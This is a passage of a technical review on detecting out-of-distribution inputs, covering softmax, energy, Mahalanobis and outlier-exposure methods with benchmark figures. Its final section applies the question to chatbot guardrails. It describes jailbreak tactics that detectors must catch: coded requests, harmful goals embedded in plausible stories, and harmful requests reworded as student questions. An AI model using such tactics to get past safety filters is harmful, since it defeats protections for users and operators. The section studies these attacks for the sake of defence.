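Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed rejecting an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. They knew that these probabilities were too high to take literally, since their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average of 91%. But real digits usually got a higher probability, so it still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 when a classifier for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, was used to detect photographs of scenes. Unknown inputs closer to the training data were harder to detect. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects, the AUROC for detecting posts on the other five was only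 0.75.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the class scores, which softmax ignores:

energy = −log(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

The logarithm is the natural one, and low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input. Suppose a classifier gives one image scores of 10, 0 and 0 and another image scores of 2, −8 and −8. The highest score is ten points above the others in both cases, so softmax gives both images 99.99% and no threshold can separate them. The logarithm of the sum is almost exactly 10 for the first image and 2 for the second. Their energies are therefore about −10 and −2, and a threshold of −6 accepts the first and rejects the second. The two methods are related by a simple equation:

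log(maximum softmax probability) = highest score + energy

Familiar images tend to have a higher top score and a lower energy than unfamiliar ones, so adding the two cancels part of the difference used to detect unknown classes.

Liu and colleagues found a real case much like this one. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image a softmax probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but the two images' energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unknown images, using energy instead of softmax raised the average catch rate from 49% to 67% at a false alarm rate of 5%. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and it fell for house numbers and textures. How much energy helps therefore depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

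Liu and colleagues' explanation of why energy works also has a gap. They argue that training lowers the energy of the training examples, but the objective they analyse uses softmax probabilities, which do not change if all the scores for an image rise or fall by the same amount. Training therefore rewards the right differences between scores without directly controlling their overall level, which is the information the energy score adds.

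### Distance from the known classes

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses a network's features. It computes the average feature list μ of each class and a matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. For an input with features f, the score is:

Mahalanobis score = −(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), using the class that gives the highest value

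This is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class average, with each direction measured relative to its normal variation. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 3 units from the average in the first feature has a squared distance of 9, while an input 10 units from the average in the second has a squared distance of only 1.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that distance from the training data as a whole worked almost as well as distance from the nearest class, so separating the data by class adds little. The original Mahalanobis method also combines several layers of the network, weighting them with a logistic regression that has to be fitted on examples of both known and unknown classes.

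### When a model finds foreign images more likely

A detector can also use a density model, which learns from the training data how likely different images are, and reject the unlikely ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that this can fail completely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on new CIFAR-10 images and on images of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower number means a more likely image. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

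A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, at 1.83 bits per dimension against 2.96 (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). Two other types of density model had the same problem. In the reverse case, Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the difference by the averages and variances of the two datasets and the shape of the model's density.

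An input can also have high density without being typical. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with an image made of 3,072 numbers drawn independently from a bell curve around zero. The densest image is all zeros, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units away from it. A detector could test for typicality instead, but someone must decide which property should be typical. The all-zero image, for example, has an ordinary average value but a very unusual distance from zero.

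Li and colleagues also show that a more accurate density model can be worse at detecting unknown inputs. Suppose acceptable inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the acceptable numbers has an AUROC of 0.86, because it also ranks very low numbers as unlikely. A wrong model centred far to the left has an AUROC of 0.92, because it ranks larger numbers as less likely. An ideal detector would compare how likely an input is among unknown inputs with how likely it is among acceptable ones, but a model of acceptable data estimates only the second likelihood.

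### More accurate classifiers

By 2021 researchers had published many specialised methods for open-set recognition. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked in *Open-Set Recognition* whether these were better than a well-trained ordinary classifier. They trained three methods on the standard datasets and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. They then compared many types of network on 1,000 known ImageNet classes and two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

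Vaze and colleagues tested the correlation directly by improving the simple baseline with longer training, more varied versions of the training images and other standard techniques. Its accuracy and AUROC rose together. When they used the highest raw score instead of the softmax probability, the improved baseline beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they gave a leading specialised method the same improvements, its advantage over the baseline became negligible.

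Their two ImageNet tests also show a weakness in the 2013 openness formula, which only counts classes. Both tests are equally open by this formula because each has 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes, although one is designed to be much harder.

Vaze and colleagues suggest that when a classifier is more accurate, its confidence scores better match how often it is right, so low confidence becomes a better warning. This is well supported for known classes, but applying it to unknown ones rests on intuition. One network, a vision transformer, departed from the trend. It had been pretrained on a larger collection that contained the supposedly unknown classes.

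### Near and far OOD in 2025 and 2026

Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, use OpenOOD, a set of shared datasets and test procedures with separate tests for near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, according to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), the near tests use other everyday objects, and the far tests use digits, house numbers, textures and places. Researchers still compare new methods with the older scores. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with more than 20 others, including OpenMax, softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores.

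The table gives catch rates at a false alarm rate of 5%. The first four rows come from *RankOOD* (2025) and are averages over several collections. The last three come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) and are each for a single collection.

| Method | Known classes | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | ImageNet | 45% | 65% |
| OpenMax | ImageNet | 37% | 67% |
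| Mahalanobis score | ImageNet | 21% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | ImageNet | 8% | 19% |
| CLIP with negative texts | ImageNet | 39% | 82% (textures) |
| CLIP with negative texts | CIFAR-100 | 40% | 99.99% (digits) |
| CLIP with negative texts | CIFAR-10 | 63% | 100% (digits) |

The two groups of rows use different networks and tests, so comparing near and far OOD within each row is more informative than comparing the groups. Among the older methods, OpenMax is slightly better than softmax on far OOD and clearly worse on near OOD. The Mahalanobis ensemble can do worse than guessing. For CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are also everyday objects and animals, *BootOOD* (2025) reports that the ensemble has an AUROC of 0.47 on near OOD and 0.66 on far OOD.

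The last three rows use CLIP, a model trained on a very large number of captioned images. The method compares each image with the names of the known classes and with "negative texts", which describe other things. A classifier trained only on known classes has neither the captioned images nor the negative texts to help it. Even with both, the method misses about 60% of near-OOD images in two of the three tests.

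Far OOD inputs aren't always easy to detect either. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a category of "extreme" OOD to the existing benchmarks because some detectors still have trouble with inputs that are even further from the training data. It also follows the benchmarks' official procedure for choosing a detector's settings, which uses a separate set of OOD images where one is available. A detector trained without negative examples may therefore score well partly because its settings were tuned on them.

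### The 2025 critique

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the underlying problem. A classifier for cats and dogs only has to learn the features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane happens to have features that the network associates with dogs, the network may confidently label it a dog. Existing methods measure whether an input has unusual features or whether the network's choice among known classes is uncertain, which is different from measuring whether the input belongs to no known class.

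Distance can fail to reveal an unknown class. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of new images from these classes correctly. But its features for dogs were almost the same as for cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54 for detecting the dogs, barely better than guessing.

A network's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image belongs to an unknown class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one known class, so a network can reasonably be uncertain about them. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, an unknown class, as about known images. Across 14 networks and three collections of unknown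 images, the maximum softmax probability detected an average of about 34% of the unknown images at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Some methods detect unknown classes by measuring uncertainty about a network's parameters, for example by training several networks and comparing their predictions. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, whether or not unknown classes exist. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, adding more training data made such a detector worse.

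They also tested a language model, BART, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the softmax score caught only 4% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions and 17% from one based on questions about Wikipedia. The caption result is weaker evidence than it looks, because that dataset poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so a user might well want the model to accept those pairs. The Wikipedia dataset poses a different task, so the low catch rate there is more worrying.

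To find out how much information the features lacked, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images. They call it an oracle because a real detector would not have unknown examples to train on. In a hard near-OOD test, the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. Ordinary detectors did even worse, partly because they used irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one collection of unknown images could make detection worse on others.

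### Replies to the critique

Bendale and Boult had already distinguished uncertainty from novelty, describing a softmax threshold as a way to reject uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel had also warned against reading softmax percentages as confidence, but showed that they were still useful for detection. An imperfect indicator can be worth having, particularly for far OOD, where images clearly differ in content and style. Fang and colleagues interpret their theory to mean that detection is learnable in such cases. Li and colleagues accept that existing methods sometimes give reasonable results, so their argument is strongest against relying on these methods for near OOD.

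Better networks may also reduce the problem. Li and colleagues tested 54 networks and, like Vaze and colleagues, found that more accurate ones generally detected unknown classes better. But among networks with an accuracy of about 75% or more, AUROC was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the unknown test images came. These networks did well partly because the unknown classes were not new to them.

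Benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a document classifier whose detector had an AUROC of 0.33 on near OOD, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test used office memos as the unknown class, but the training data also contained memos, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.91. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no sign that this mistake was common. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the pair.

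Balachandran presents this as complementing the critique, not rebutting it, and the corrected tests support part of it. Across 19 settings without the error, a linear classifier trained with labels for both kinds of input reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. The information was often present in the network, but detectors without the labels could not identify which part of it was relevant.

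The oracle is a linear classifier, so it may miss differences that a more flexible one could find, and its errors are not a strict lower limit for every detector that uses the same features. It also trains on examples from the same collection it is tested on, which real developers rarely have. Its lead over ordinary detectors therefore shows how much negative examples help when they closely match the test. Examples of other unknown classes may help much less.

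## Do examples of what to reject help with other things to reject?

Negative examples are much more useful if learning to reject one kind of thing also makes a system better at rejecting others. Image recognition experiments since 2018 show that this happens. The benefit is often large for unknown classes that look very different from the known ones, but it can be small or absent for those that look similar.

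### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training a classifier on a large side collection of outliers as well as on the known classes. For known images, the training objective is the usual one, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. For outliers, it rewards spreading the probability evenly over all classes:

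loss = −log(probability of the correct class of x) + λ × H(x′)

H(x′) = −(1 ÷ k) × sum of log(probability of each class for x′)

Here x is a known image, x′ is an outlier and k is the number of classes. Training minimises the average loss, and the weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. For the raccoon that the model gave 84% dog, 11% cat and 4% horse, H is 1.84. H is lowest, at 1.10, when each class gets a third. After training, the detector still rejects an input if its highest softmax probability is low.

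The test is informative only if the test outliers stay out of training. For CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and deleted every image that also appears in CIFAR. For two classifiers of larger photographs, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed the images in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. For text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia. To choose λ, they used noise and distorted versions of the known images instead of the test outliers. These precautions exclude particular images, but a web collection as large as 80 Million Tiny Images probably contains other photographs of many things in the test.

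The table gives AUROCs for some of the tests.

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Without outliers | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Icons and emojis | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 365 kinds of scene | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.62 | 0.63 |
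| 200 ImageNet classes | 800 other ImageNet classes | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Outlier exposure cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarm rate at a catch rate of 95% from 35% to 9.5%, averaged over eight sets of unknown images. It raised the average AUROC of a classifier of newsgroup posts from 0.83 to 0.98. The house-number classifier got better at detecting emojis even though its training outliers were ordinary photographs. Outlier exposure also partly corrected a density model that rated house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images, raising its AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.16 to 0.76.

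Two of the near-OOD tests show almost no gain. *BootOOD* points out that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions that such tests require. The exception is the last row of the table, where the training and test outliers both come from the wider ImageNet collection. That shared source can't fully explain the gain, because the CIFAR images also appear in 80 Million Tiny Images and outlier exposure barely helped there. Part of the gain may come from cropping, since Hendrycks and colleagues could crop only some of the unknown images in the same way as the known ones.

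They found that the classifier lost little accuracy. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.16% to 5.27%, but fell to 4.26% when it saw outliers from the start of training. Li and colleagues got a worse result in 2025 with a different network and outliers from another photograph collection. Detection improved on most of their tests but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Accuracy on the known classes also fell, and by more than 10% when the images had an unfamiliar appearance. A food classifier trained this way might fail on the pencil sketch of a hot dog.

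### Varied outliers and near misses

The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, is higher for better detectors, was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. But using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images made almost no difference.

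*An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) tested variety more directly by training a detector for mobile robots on between one and twelve types of anomaly, with 30 random selections of types for each number. Training mainly improved detection of the types it included. Detection of other types improved only slightly, once training covered more than six types.

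A narrow set of outliers can also teach the wrong rule. In an experiment with coloured digits in *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a detector trained with broad outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.98. A detector trained only on blue examples of the real anomalies had an AUROC of 0.75, because it learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly and failed to generalise to other colours.

Outliers close to the known classes may be more informative than distant ones. As with the number 6 in Gold's game, an example is useful if the possible classifiers would label it differently. Many different classifiers can reject random noise, so training on noise does little to narrow down where the boundary should be. When Hendrycks and colleagues used known images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. In their text experiments,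 detection improved significantly when they removed easy cues by making the outliers look more like the known data. But giving extra weight to the hardest outliers made the detector slightly worse at rejecting noise.

Training on near misses of a single kind can do more serious damage to the detection of other anomalies. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors that also saw one kind of anomaly. One dataset contained normal and improper uses of mobile phone frequencies. Training on a kind of misuse that resembled normal signals raised the catch rate for it and a related kind from almost zero to more than 93%, but lowered the rate for two dissimilar kinds by more than 50%.

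Training on anomalies that looked very different from the normal data was safer. In a clothing dataset with tops as the normal class, training on sneakers raised the catch rate to 80% or more for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and left the other classes about the same. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies that resemble the normal data change the detector's scores more, which helps with similar anomalies but can hurt with others. Training on shirts and sneakers together improved detection of most kinds of clothing but still reduced detection of trousers, which resembled neither.

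### A "none of these" class

A classifier can also learn an extra class for everything it should reject. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) argues for this option because ordinary networks can become extremely confident far from their training data. With a reject class, the network might confidently choose "reject" instead of a known class, though training isn't guaranteed to produce this result. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried a reject class and found it worked less well than spreading the predictions evenly across the known classes.

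Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, compared the two approaches on ImageNet. They tested each classifier on new images from the negative classes it had trained on, and on images from classes it had never seen. The table gives AUROCs for the maximum softmax probability. "Even predictions" is a method very similar to outlier exposure.

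| Known classes | Classes to reject | No negatives | "None of these" class | Even predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Seen: other four-legged animals | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Dogs | New: devices, vehicles, food and others | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Some kinds of dog | Seen: other kinds of dog | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Some kinds of dog | New: other four-legged animals | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
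| Mixed categories | Seen: similar classes | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Mixed categories | New: similar classes | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The "none of these" class improved the detection of seen classes by 0.10 to 0.18, but of new classes by at most 0.01. Training the classifier to make even predictions generalised better, particularly in the first test, where varied near misses for dogs also helped it reject vehicles and food. In the mixed test, the gain was 0.18 for seen classes and 0.03 for new ones. The comparison between the methods is not entirely fair, because Bisgin and colleagues gave each negative example less weight when training the "none of these" class, to stop the many negatives from dominating.

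They also warn against relying on AUROC, since it doesn't measure whether the classifier labels known images correctly. They prefer to measure the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly at a threshold where it accepts 10% of the images it should reject. In the mixed test, evenly spread predictions raised this share from 43% to 66% for seen negatives, but only from 54% to 57% for new ones.

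Li and colleagues showed in a small experiment how a "none of these" class can fail. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. The network could reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that the extra class works only if its examples are representative of what the system will meet. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares methods for classifying plant diseases, likewise treats results with such a class as a rough upper limit on performance when the developer already knows the outliers.

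### Synthetic outliers

If suitable outliers are hard to find, a developer can generate them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a method that trains an image generator alongside a CIFAR-10 classifier to produce outliers near the classifier's boundary. The average AUROC rose only from 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.97 after further training on real, varied outliers.

Later methods did better. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates features instead of pictures. It estimates how the features of each known class vary, samples unlikely feature lists from the edge of that distribution, and trains the network to treat them as unknown. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for VOS on an object detection task, against 0.90 for outlier exposure with real images. VOS needs no outside data, but its outliers can differ from the known classes only in features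 that the network already computes. If the network computes the same features for dogs and cats, sampling around the features of cats will not teach it to reject dogs.

Adapting the outliers to the task can help a great deal. *RODEO* (2025) compares a fixed set of ImageNet outliers with outliers adapted to each dataset. On CT scans of the head, the AUROC was 0.62 with the fixed set and 0.87 with the adapted outliers. Ordinary photographs look nothing like a brain scan, so a detector can learn to reject them without learning what an abnormal scan looks like. Adapting the outliers made no difference on CIFAR-10 and gave slightly worse results on photographs of industrial defects.

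*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) tests whether synthetic outliers, made by inserting generated objects into street photographs, help with objects missing from the training set. Removing 20 kinds of object from the training set lowered overall performance, but the detector still generalised to objects it had not trained on. The paper attributes the fall to the loss of variety rather than to the loss of those particular objects. A quarter of the synthetic outliers gave most of the benefit.

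Researchers still choose outliers largely by trial and error. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of methods for finding unknown objects on roads, warns that detectors may overfit to the outliers they train on and notes that there is little research on which outliers to use.

### Pretraining and a few examples

The CIFAR-100 classifier in the 2018 experiments was trained from scratch, and outlier exposure hardly helped it detect CIFAR-10 images. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and detected CIFAR-10 images with the Mahalanobis score, which needs no outliers. Their best network raised the record AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96. Fort and colleagues also tried a slightly easier version of the task themselves, picking out the CIFAR-10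 images, and scored about 0.96.

The improvement also depended on the type of network and on whether it was pretrained with labels. Another type of network, pretrained on the same collection, reached only 0.82 in its smaller version and 0.90 in its larger one. A network pretrained without labels scored 0.89, while one pretrained with them scored 0.93 at about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) also finds that networks pretrained with labels are much better at detecting unknown classes that resemble their pretraining data, so learning to tell similar images apart evidently helps more than just processing them.

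Fort and colleagues then added a few outliers, training a simple linear classifier on the network's features to choose among the 100 known classes and the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used the total probability of the known classes as the score. The AUROC rose to 0.987 with one image of each CIFAR-10 class and to 0.995 with ten of each. When the network had not been fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the AUROC with one image per class was only 0.89, so the examples were most useful when the features already separated the known classes well.

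These outliers came from the same ten classes as the test images, so the result shows only that a pretrained network needs very few examples to reject a particular kind of thing. It doesn't show whether the network would also reject other kinds.

### Rejecting by name

Fort and colleagues also tried replacing the outlier images with the names of their classes. They used CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, which can measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. The method compares each picture with a list of known and outlier class names, turns the matches into probabilities with softmax, and adds up the probabilities of the known names. For example, if the list has only the CIFAR-100 names, "pickup truck" may be a good match for a picture of a truck. Adding the CIFAR-10 name "truck" provides a better match, so the total for the known names falls.

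With only the CIFAR-100 names, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was 0.69. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised it to 0.947, although CLIP had no further training on either set of images. For images of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.997. Fort and colleagues tried creating outlier labels by putting "the opposite of" in front of each CIFAR-100 name, but this lowered the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.61.

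The names worked because CLIP had already learned from 400 million captioned images what trucks and frogs look like. The word "truck" only indicates which part of that knowledge to use, and contains no information itself about how trucks look. If pretraining had included no trucks, or no captions connecting them to the word, the name should have been of little use, though a few pictures might still have helped. This is an inference from how the method works, since Fort and colleagues did not test it by removing classes from the pretraining data.

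Some experiments have tested whether detecting unknown classes depends on having seen them in pretraining. *OpenPatch* (2023) removed all classes related to the test from the pretraining data of a detector for 3D objects. Performance fell slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to having less data. *In or Out?* (2023) finds that most detectors do better on unknown classes that also appear in ImageNet-21K, but cautions that the groups it compares, of 9 and 55 classes, also differ in difficulty. A network's features can thus reveal that an object is unfamiliar even if the network never learned about it. Rejecting something by name is different because it requires a link between the word and the thing.

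Someone also has to know which names to supply, and the 0.947 depended on having the exact names of the test classes. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a language model to suggest outlier classes, and reports average AUROCs above 0.99 on several far-OOD tests. Near-OOD detection remains harder, as the earlier results for CLIP with negative texts showed.

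Some unknown classes cannot be named in advance. Fort and colleagues trained a classifier on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Pretraining on unlabelled DNA raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.77. Adding 100 examples of each new class raised it to 0.88, but the classifier had then already seen examples of the classes it was meant to detect as unknown.

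## Is a harmful request an unfamiliar one?

A developer who uses an out-of-distribution detector to protect a chatbot doesn't need negative examples, but does assume that harmful requests will be unfamiliar and harmless ones familiar. A request's familiarity depends on the training data, not on the harm that could result if the chatbot complied.

### Four kinds of request

Suppose a developer trains a detector on everyday requests in English, all of them acceptable. New requests then fall into four groups.

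| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A thank-you note to a neighbour | A fake customer review of the user's own restaurant |
| Unfamiliar | A knitting pattern in Latin verse | The same fake review, requested in a home-made code |

The detector can catch the coded request for a fake review, but it will probably miss the plain one, which closely resembles a request for help with an honest review. It will also flag the knitting pattern, as a detector that reacts to anything unusual would reject the pencil sketch of a hot dog.

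Unfamiliarity is a fair sign of harm only if most harmful requests are unfamiliar and most harmless ones are familiar. If most harmful requests are familiar, the detector misses most of them, unless the developer lowers the threshold so far that it flags ordinary requests too. Harmless requests that are unfamiliar cause false alarms.

Both conditions are easiest to meet when a chatbot has a narrow job. For *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose virtual assistant answers questions about invoices and accounts. Nearly all the assistant's legitimate requests concern tolls, and refusing to write a knitting pattern would matter little to the company. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that nearly all methods do extremely well when the normal inputs are mathematics problems and the inputs to reject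 are about philosophy, literature or cooking. Recipes are harmless, so in this case the detector only keeps the chatbot on its subject.

The assumption is also reasonable for some disguised requests. If a chatbot already refuses the plain wording, a user who wants an answer has to change it, and a request in code is easy to tell from ordinary English. Ganguly and colleagues go further and argue that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that contradict this by putting a harmful goal inside a fluent, plausible story, leaving no obvious trace in the structure of the text. Plenty of people ask chatbots for stories, so neither the format nor the wording has to be unusual.

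A general-purpose chatbot is the hardest case. Its users ask about almost anything, so many harmless requests are unfamiliar, and a harmful request can resemble any of the thousands of ordinary requests in the training data.

### Training on safe requests alone

Ganguly and colleagues built a detector called T3 that comes close to the pure form of the idea. They treated about 40,000 harmless requests from three public collections as normal. Three language models convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. T3 then measures how well a new request fits among the safe ones, for example by checking whether it is as close to a safe request as that request's nearest neighbours are. A statistical model trained on these measurements for safe requests turns the new request's measurements into a score.

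The table gives results for one version of T3. The false alarm rates are for a catch rate of 95%.

| Harmful inputs | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive social media posts (OffensEval) | 0.99 | 2% |
| Toxic text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.97 | 17% |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.96 | 17% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.81 | 59% |
| Harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | 0.76 | 68% |
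| Harmful requests (BeaverTails) | 0.61 | 88% |

The harmless test requests came from the same collections as the training data, and the harmful inputs came from elsewhere. Social media posts differ from chatbot requests in many ways besides being offensive, so T3 may have detected them partly by their format, and it might flag a friendly post as well. The harmful requests have more in common with the training data, and three of the four sets, all but AdvBench, were much harder to detect.

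T3 did well on one set of attacks that seem designed to defeat it, which rewrite harmful requests as innocent questions from a student. Its AUROC was 0.98 and its false alarm rate was 4.4%. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that resembling a safe request is not enough to evade the detector. But students with genuine questions might use much the same wording, so the false alarm rate on their questions matters more here than the rate on requests in general.

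T3 and every other method scored an AUROC of about 0.5, roughly chance level, on a dataset of paired chatbot answers in which the answers people preferred counted as normal and the ones they rejected as harmful. Even the preferred answers contained a lot of profanity, and the two answers in a pair could differ by a single word. Ganguly and colleagues blame the normal data, and argue that T3 works when its training set represents safe use. This explanation is sensible, but it weakens the claim that a developer only needs to understand what is safe, because someone has to recognise harmful text to remove it from the training set.

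### How harmful examples enter the detector

Other detectors that treat attacks as unfamiliar inputs use harmful examples more directly. AdaptiveGuard even counts plainly worded harmful requests as normal. Its normal data consists of 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all under 100 characters. It flags a prompt whose Mahalanobis distances from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt are both above a threshold. A flag therefore means that the prompt is of a new kind, not that it is harmful. A separate output of the same model classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and this classification determines which ones are blocked.

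Yang and colleagues also trained AdaptiveGuard on 17,176 attack prompts, with an objective that pushes the scores of attack prompts away from those of normal prompts. This is a form of outlier exposure, so the detector has seen many negative examples like those it should flag. They set the threshold from the normal training data alone, trying values that 10%, 5% or 1% of that data would exceed. The 1% threshold gave the best test result.

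Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, designed a detector for models that accept images as well as text. Their normal data is tiny, just 239 harmless pairs of an image and a question from a collection called MM-Vet. They used no real attacks in training, but altered the harmless pairs in three ways to create artificial ones:

- They broke the link between image and text, for example by swapping in a question about another picture or covering part of the image.
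- They inserted a harmful concept from a prepared list into both the question and the image.
- They added a misleading template to the question, and sometimes a distracting phrase to the image.

SelfGuard learns to separate the altered pairs from the originals and adds up three scores, one for each kind of change. Its AUROC was about 0.98 across three collections of attacks.

Jing and colleagues describe this as learning from benign data only, but the list of harmful concepts is a condensed set of negative examples. The list was also important to the result. Without the part of SelfGuard that uses it, the AUROCs were between 0.91 and 0.93. Used alone on one of the collections, that part had an AUROC of 0.74 with one category of harm on the list and 0.91 with thirteen. But the part that only checks whether image and text match had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.92 by itself, with no information about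 harm. Many attacks on these models combine an image and a text that don't belong together, so unfamiliarity is informative in this setting.

Choosing SelfGuard's threshold can also require harmful examples. Jing and colleagues set it on separate validation data. In their analysis, a threshold of 0.45 gave the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, and measuring that balance requires examples of both attacks and harmless requests. Raising the threshold to 0.50 cut the share of attacks caught from 92% to 69%.

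Farzam and colleagues' detector, FrameShield, looks for unusual framing, meaning the way a request is presented, as distinct from its goal. They first trained a small network to split a language model's internal activations into separate representations of the goal and the framing. The training data paired prompts that had the same goal in different framings, or the same framing with different goals, and it included many harmful prompts. FrameShield then uses the framing representations of about 1,200 harmless prompts as its reference for normal framing. It finds the main directions in which these representations vary and scores a new prompt by how far its framing representation departs from those directions. The threshold is the score that 95% of harmless prompts should stay below.

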